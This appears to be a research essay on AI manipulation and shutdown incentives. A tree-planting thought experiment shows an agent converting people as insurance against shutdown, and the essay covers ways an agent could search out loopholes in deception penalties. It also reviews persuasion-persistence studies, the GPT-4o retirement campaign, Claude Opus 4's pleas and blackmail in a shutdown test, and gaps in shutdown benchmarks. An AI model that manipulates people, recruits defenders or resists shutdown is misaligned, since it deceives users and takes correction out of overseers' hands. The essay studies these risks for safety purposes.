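A different baseline can separate them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline, with one cap on each step and another on the total. They suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. An honest tutor would also have taught the student about erosion, who might then have rated planting at 7, but would not have told the follower about a flood that wasn't coming. Measured from this baseline, the shift is 1 for the student and 6 for the follower. This result depends on the designers choosing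 an honest tutor, since the follower's shift might have disappeared if they had chosen a salesman.

The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If an agent made someone equally likely to become fanatically devoted to trees or hostile to them, the average might not change, and the agent would then use none of its allowance.

Counting changes in preference has a more basic problem. The follower has always wanted a dry house, and the agent changed only her belief about what would keep it dry. The student may have changed more deeply, since forestry is now part of how he sees himself. A penalty for changing people's underlying goals could therefore apply in the student's case but not in the follower's. Kanwal and Tran cover the follower's case with a separate rule that a system must not increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape what a person wants.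 The fake survey breaks this rule, but the lesson on erosion doesn't.

Of the measures so far, this one handles the two cases best. It would catch even an agent that misled the follower with true statements, because it depends on what she ends up believing. But using it requires knowing both what she believes and the right answer. It also wouldn't cover an agent that won over a lonely person through friendship without giving them any false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran propose a framework but haven't tested it on people.

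### No credit for changed minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't charge the agent for changing people. They give it no credit for anything it gains by doing so. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm through deliberate interference. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The agent then scores each action a as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have under some default action, ā:

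score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The agent may know that a speech would change people's minds, but it calculates the score as if their minds had not changed. Causal indifference treats the shutdown button similarly.

In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective chooses its route as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long one.

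Suppose the designers mark the residents' devotion to trees as delicate, with Hire as the default action. In version B, where converts also help while the agent runs, the agent must leave both that help and the 6 hectares they would plant after a shutdown out of its score. Converting then scores 9 + 10 = 19 if the agent keeps running and 9 if it shuts down. Hiring scores 20 and 10, which is better in both cases, so an ordinary maximiser, a neutral agent and an agent with utility indifference would all hire. The path-specific objective removes both the insurance motive and the reason to win by-product advocates, while none of the earlier designs removed both.

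It does nothing about converts the agent wins by accident. Suppose a lesson on erosion would improve the hired workers' technique and add 0.1 hectare, but would also leave some of them so devoted that they will plant 6 hectares after a shutdown. The agent gives the lesson because 20.1 hectares is more than 20, and the workers' devotion counts neither for nor against giving it. If an honest mistake in a survey had frightened the follower into planting, the agent would also gain nothing by correcting the mistake.

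When Farquhar and colleagues gave the ice-cream agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. They also tested the method on simulated recommenders whose users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. That is less reassuring for an agent that talks to millions of people, since even rare accidents would add up.

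### Intent, secrecy and bypassed reasoning

Designers could penalize an AI for manipulation but not for honest teaching. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues describe four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, whether the person is unaware of the influence, and whether the influence does harm.

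Intent has the most exact tests. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates one by Ward and colleagues. Under this test, an agent meant to cause an outcome if another action would have suited it at least as well had the outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

In version A, where converts add nothing while the agent runs, an ordinary maximiser facing a 50% chance of Press prefers converting people, which scores 17, to hiring them, which scores 15. If 6 hectares were sure to appear after a shutdown anyway, hiring would score 18 and the agent would switch, so it intended its converts to carry on after a shutdown. In version B, an agent with utility indifference prefers converting by 21 to 20, and the same guarantee changes neither score. By this test, it intended to get the converts' help while it ran, but didn't intend to leave a movement behind. A penalty for intended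 lasting influence would therefore apply to an agent that converts people as insurance against shutdown, but not to one that creates lasting advocates as a by-product.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a test by Henry Ashton, modelled on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, foresaw the result, benefits from it and can observe when it occurs. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses much the same conditions to explain what it means for an AI system to manipulate "purposefully". Read literally, these conditions would excuse every agent that plans for people to carry on its goals after it shuts down, because it could no longer observe what they do.

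Secrecy is another common criterion. According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't accept it has been coerced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influencing people without their "full awareness or understanding", and lists telling it apart from legitimate influence as an open difficulty. The deceived follower is a hard case because she knows that an AI wants her to plant trees, and only the fake survey is hidden from her. The student probably doesn't know how the agent chose his examples, so he isn't fully aware either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats secrecy as a common feature of manipulation, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Emotional blackmail, for example, can happen openly.

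Other definitions focus on the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately "circumventing or depreciating" someone's capacity to reason. The follower reasons well enough, since planting trees is a sensible response to the flood she expects. The definition covers her only because it treats deliberately causing false beliefs as a special case. *CogManip* (2026) makes a similar definition easier to apply by dividing manipulation into 15 strategies in three groups: distorting information, exploiting emotions and covert strategic tactics. The list helps people score transcripts, but for some strategies they need knowledge from outside the conversation. For example, someone who tells a nervous traveller about recent plane crashes may be saying nothing false, so the transcript alone may not show whether this is manipulation.

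The definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) doesn't require intent. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, the person's response must benefit the system, and there must be bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or repercussions. This definition correctly classifies both the student and the follower. But it may be too broad, as its authors acknowledge, because it could also cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

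### The search for a loophole

Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception because the agent will search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. The same objection applies to a penalty based on any of these definitions, since it leaves the agent's reason to influence people in place.

Suppose that in version A, with a 50% chance of Press, the agent loses 5 points for deception, and honest teaching would win too few people to be worthwhile. Using the fake survey then scores 12, less than the 15 for hiring. But a one-sided history of real floods would win the same converts for half a hectare more effort than the survey, and scores 16.5. If the designers add one-sided histories to the definition of deception, the agent might start a planting club where newcomers stay because they like the other members. If that takes one hectare more effort than the survey, it scores 16. The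 penalty makes hiring the best option only if every method the designers have overlooked takes over 2 hectares more effort than the survey.

Soares and colleagues object to the search even if it finds nothing, writing that "any code that runs the search seems dangerous". Programmers who build a system that looks for ways to harm them have already made a mistake, even if they are sure the search will fail.

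Holtman makes the more practical objection that nobody can build a sensor that gives a clear signal of unwanted manipulation. By contrast, designers can penalize a robot for breaking a vase because they can build a sensor that detects broken vases, and they might even use video to detect a robot restraining someone who is walking towards its controls. Holtman's claim seems right in the general case, although some kinds of manipulation leave evidence. A transcript of the follower's conversation might look just like the student's, but an auditor could check whether the survey exists.

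Both objections are reasons to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate rather than penalise the result. In an example from Hudson, an agent in a grid world has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If the designers penalise it for refusing the request, it detours to a button that blocks such requests. If they reward it for accepting, it goes out of its way to trigger one. Hudson therefore removes the incentive for the whole class of actions that prevent updates. For persuasion, the path-specific objective comes closest to doing the same, because it gives the agent no credit for changing people's minds and so no reason to look for clever ways to do it.

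A rough detector would also be more useful with such an agent, because it would only need to catch accidents. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making people type out a project's name before they delete it prevents accidental deletions but wouldn't stop a saboteur. A list of manipulative strategies could likewise catch accidents by an agent that wasn't trying to get around it.

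This reply is strong, but designers still have to define what counts as delicate. If they include residents' love of trees but leave out their beliefs about floods, the agent gets full credit for the follower's planting and has a reason to search again. If they mark nearly everything in people's minds as delicate, they still need an exception for hiring, which works by changing what people plan to do. A tree-planting agent could probably manage with a narrow exception, but a tutor that got no credit for what its pupils learned would have no reason to teach them.

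### Whose preferences judge the change

Even with a perfect measure of influence, designers would have to decide which changes are bad, and the person being influenced may judge a change differently before and after it happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would never want to see conspiracy material before the change but would always want it afterwards.

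The paper compares eight ways of choosing the judge, five of which can be applied to a resident whom the agent might convert. Suppose she rates each year of devoted planting at −4 by her old preferences and +6 by her new ones, and each year of her ordinary life at 0 by both. The agent looks three years ahead, and her preferences change at the end of the first year.

| Preferences that judge the change | Score for converting her | What the agent does |
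|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | −12 | Leaves her alone |
| Those she has at the time | −4 + 6 + 6 = 8 | Converts her |
| Her final ones | 18 | Converts her |
| Those she would have had without the agent, if they stayed the same | −12 | Leaves her alone |
| All of them, with a veto for each | −12 and 18 | Leaves her alone |

Of the other three, one rules out any change from how her preferences would have developed anyway, one covers only the next step, and one relies on preferences the designers consider correct.

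Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight either risks bad influence or restricts the agent too much. Serving a person's initial preferences looks safe, but it can also reward influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there. The veto protects every version of a person, but it can leave the agent with no permitted actions. If the student's younger self would have been appalled at giving up law for forestry, the agent couldn't teach him about erosion.

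None of these rules distinguishes the student from the follower if their scores are the same. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. The judgement therefore has to consider how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shift over time, also concludes that designers need to understand the mechanism behind such shifts. A later choice may deserve more weight if it reflects a well-formed preference, and less if the person had stopped thinking carefully.

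One source of evidence is what people say later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses criteria that separate distorted values from legitimate development. Signs of distortion include users saying that the AI talked them into a moral position, or that they regret following its reasoning. Such regret is good evidence, but people who are still deceived won't express it, like the follower who still believes in the flood. An agent that deceives people thoroughly would therefore leave less evidence than a clumsy one. Kanwal and Tran's rule that people must endorse the result at the end has the same weakness.

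Asking people beforehand might also help. In the 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they would like to change, and later whether they approve of how they did. The follower could pass both checks, because she wanted advice about floods and is still grateful for it, so designers would also need something like the disclosure test. People also can't say much in advance about changes they don't expect. A student who signs up for a course on soil is unlikely to say whether he would let it change his career.

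The answer also depends on when people's preferences are first measured. If the programmers shut down the tree-planting agent and install a replacement, the new agent will start in a town already devoted to trees. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI judged by Bob's initial preferences would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he was one when it started, and would bring him back if he drifted away. Similarly, a replacement judged by the townspeople's preferences at the time it was installed would have a reason to keep the old agent's converts devoted to trees.

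## How long AI influence on people lasts, and who has campaigned for a retired model

In the tree-planting example, converts reliably plant 6 hectares after a shutdown. If real people lost interest soon after their last conversation with the agent, recruiting them would do little to advance its goal after a shutdown. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how fast the effects of talking to an AI wear off. A long campaign by users of OpenAI's GPT-4o also shows how much effort some people will make for a model that its maker wants to retire. Nobody designed any of these systems to be indifferent to shutdown, so the evidence is about how long influence lasts, not what an indifferent agent would want.

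### How much of a changed opinion remains

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy in text chats with a median length of 14 minutes. The AI changed opinions more than any group of humans did, including world debating champions and professional canvassers.

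The researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later. Immediately after the chats, the AI had moved these people 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. By the follow-up, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, about 14% of the original. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

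In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of British adults, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. Results were similar in experiments on voters. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, chatbots that argued for a candidate raised support by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The experiments included 2,306 people in the United States, according to Nature Asia, and about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American.

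Two studies found no decline in AI's influence on people after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation could make 400 people more willing to admit they might be wrong. The effect was the same size 14 days later, although the margin of error is wide enough that nearly half of the effect could have disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgments were slightly larger after two weeks than at first, but that result comes from about 45 people and is barely statistically significant.

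| What the AI tried to change | Effect at first | Follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.41 standard deviations | 2 weeks | about 100% |
| Moral judgments | 0.11 on an index of change | 2 weeks | no decline |
| Support for a candidate | 2–3 points | 1 month | about a third |
| Policy views (GPT-4o) | about 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Policy views (several models) | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |

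The studies used different topics, models and measures, so their figures shouldn't be joined into a single curve. The safest conclusion is that one short conversation can have a detectable effect for most of a year, but that most of its effect on political opinions has gone by then.

Interest in lasting effects grew after a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, reported in *Just the Facts*. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time, and the effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to argue without facts or evidence. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference.

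That is encouraging for the disclosure test because it suggests that evidence can still persuade people who know the AI's aim. However, these participants learned the aim before the conversation, and there was no fake survey for them to discover afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at spotting falsehoods on their own. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The follower who plants trees because of an invented flood would probably need someone to tell her that the flood was invented.

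### What fading does to the insurance motive

As a rough illustration, suppose that planting after a shutdown declines in proportion to these opinions. In version A, where converts add nothing while the agent runs, they would plant 0.84 hectares instead of 6 if 14% of the effect remained. The agent gives up 1 hectare at the start to convert them, so an ordinary maximiser would hire workers instead, however likely a shutdown was. If 40% remained, converts would plant 2.4 hectares, and the maximiser would convert people only if the chance of a shutdown exceeded about 42%, compared with one in six if the full effect lasted.

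But a 14-minute chat may take much less effort than the example assumes, which could make even weak influence worthwhile. If converting people reduced the agent's own planting by only 0.1 hectare, the 0.84 hectares would be worth having once the chance of a shutdown passed 12%.

An agent that knew its influence would fade could also keep contacting its converts for as long as it ran, or encourage them to meet one another so that they stayed enthusiastic without it. The experiments don't cover either possibility, since they mostly tested isolated conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real effects may depend on how often people talk to AI.

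### From opinions to actions

Advocacy requires action, and a change in someone's opinion is a poor predictor of whether they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI about either a real petition or a neutral topic. To sign the petition, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other.

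Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the AI's effect on people's opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on whether they signed the petition (a correlation of 0.05). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already did.

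An agent that wanted trees planted might therefore do better to find people who already love trees and prompt them to act. These people would not be advocates in the full sense, because the agent would not have given them their goal. They would probably also pass the disclosure test. A penalty based on changes in people's preferences could miss them completely, though a forecast of how many hectares people would plant without the agent should include them.

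Planting trees for years is a different kind of commitment from signing a petition, which takes a minute. The petition study's closest measure of sustained effort was a dull task in which people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money. Talking to the AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

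The only follow-up on behaviour comes from the contest with human persuaders. In its final experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new donation decision and detected no effect from either. They could have missed a small effect, but this is decent evidence that one conversation doesn't turn people into lasting donors.

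A single act can still have lasting results, as when a signature stays on a petition after the signer has forgotten it. An agent that expected to be shut down might therefore care less about keeping people's support for life than about getting them to act once, soon after it persuaded them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people keep acting for much longer. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

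Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those first days, written by 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote about losing a "digital friend". Others objected mainly to having no choice. Posts that described the change as forced were much more likely to demand rights, but only 31 posts described it that way, so this finding is suggestive at best.

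OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its style of conversation. This time it kept to its decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

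The campaign was most active around that second retirement. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, a petition to keep the model reportedly gathered more than 20,000 signatures. Users in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and some reportedly wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank.

Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count toward two reasons. These shares are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts, and the checks on its reliability are unfinished.

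Posting declined after February but didn't stop. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* on a long-time campaigner's new proposal. He asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could keep it even if the company stopped running it. If OpenAI agreed, it could no longer retire the model, because it couldn't recall the copies.

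This is the best available evidence that people's commitment to an AI system can last for more than a year. But developers could still reach versions of GPT-4o directly, so it isn't a clean test of what happens after a shutdown. The same campaigner had held a live video conversation with GPT-4o only days earlier. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date OpenAI will withdraw developers' access too.

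The campaigners also differ from the converts in the tree-planting example because they are trying to bring the model back, not carry on a project of its own. They are more like the supporters who plead with the programmers to keep the tree-planting agent running. The campaigners' pleading delayed the model's retirement once, by about six months, and then failed.

### Did the model seek its defenders?

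Nothing in these studies shows that GPT-4o sought the campaign. Users explained their protests by attachment, habit, work and anger at losing a choice, which together seem enough to explain the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also interprets the protests as grief over a lost attachment. But Wu and Lai studied what users posted, not what the model had told them in private, so neither study could rule out that the model encouraged them.

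People also campaign for products that couldn't have asked them to. In November 2026, after OpenAI announced that it would retire a ChatGPT voice mode, users started a petition called *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). Much like the GPT-4o campaigners, they complain that the company is removing something they value and depend on. A voice setting has no goals, so this supports the simpler explanation.

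A model can gain defenders without wanting them. Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. A model that pleases people may well win their loyalty, much as the tree-planting agent gains by-product advocates while pursuing something else. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the period before attachment spreads as the opportunity to regulate how such models behave.

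That warning also applies to an agent with utility indifference, because it would not give up anything to avoid gaining defenders. If a warmer manner helped it with its task even slightly, it would adopt one, and the defenders it gained could make it harder for its programmers to switch it off.

### Models that plead for themselves

Models have argued for their own survival in laboratory tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025, describes the blackmail test that Thorstad recounts. According to the card, the model strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, Anthropic's researchers had to design a scenario in which the model's only other option was to accept being replaced.

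Those pleas were attempts to persuade people to change a decision about the shutdown, so they don't show a model looking for people to continue its work afterwards. The scenario was also fictional, and a plea in a test is weak evidence of what a model would do for a goal it pursued over months.

In November 2025 Anthropic adopted a policy on retired models, partly in response to this kind of behaviour. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, though it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models.

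Keeping the weights might reassure a model that valued its own existence, but it would do less for one that wanted trees planted, because a model in storage can't work toward that goal. Unless the second model expected someone to restart it, it would have as much reason as before to want people to carry on its work.

### What shutdown tests leave out

Tests of how models respond to shutdown requests could in principle show whether models turn to people for help. The most thorough recent study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserts a request to stop into the record of a task that an AI agent has partly completed. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its trusted operator. The researchers ran 63,000 such tests on seven models, using software tasks and recordings of real developers at work.

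Most models stopped nearly every time. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of responses on the three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for any model on any set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Without the signature, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went from zero to 23%. Some of this was reasonable caution, since a model that obeys any request to stop is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had low rates of resistance, stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files.

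The scoring has no category for appeals to people. It counts postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as resistance, then sorts those responses by the reason given, such as doubts about the request or a wish to finish. On two of the three sets of tasks, a model that chose to stop could attach a short message. If it used that message to beg the user to restart it, or to ask them to finish the job, the test would record full compliance and nobody would classify the message.

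Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would also score as fully compliant. They suggest letting agents influence whether the operator asks. That would test for pleading and manipulation, but it would still miss an agent that accepted shutdown calmly because it had already found people to continue its work.

To test for the insurance motive, researchers would need to give the agent people to write to before any request arrived. They could tell the agent in some runs that it will soon be shut down and in others that it will keep running, and make clear that the people it writes to have no say in the decision. If the agent tried to win people over equally often in both cases, it would probably want their help while it ran. If it tried more often when it expected to be shut down, and asked them to carry on without it, that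 would be the first direct evidence of recruitment as insurance.
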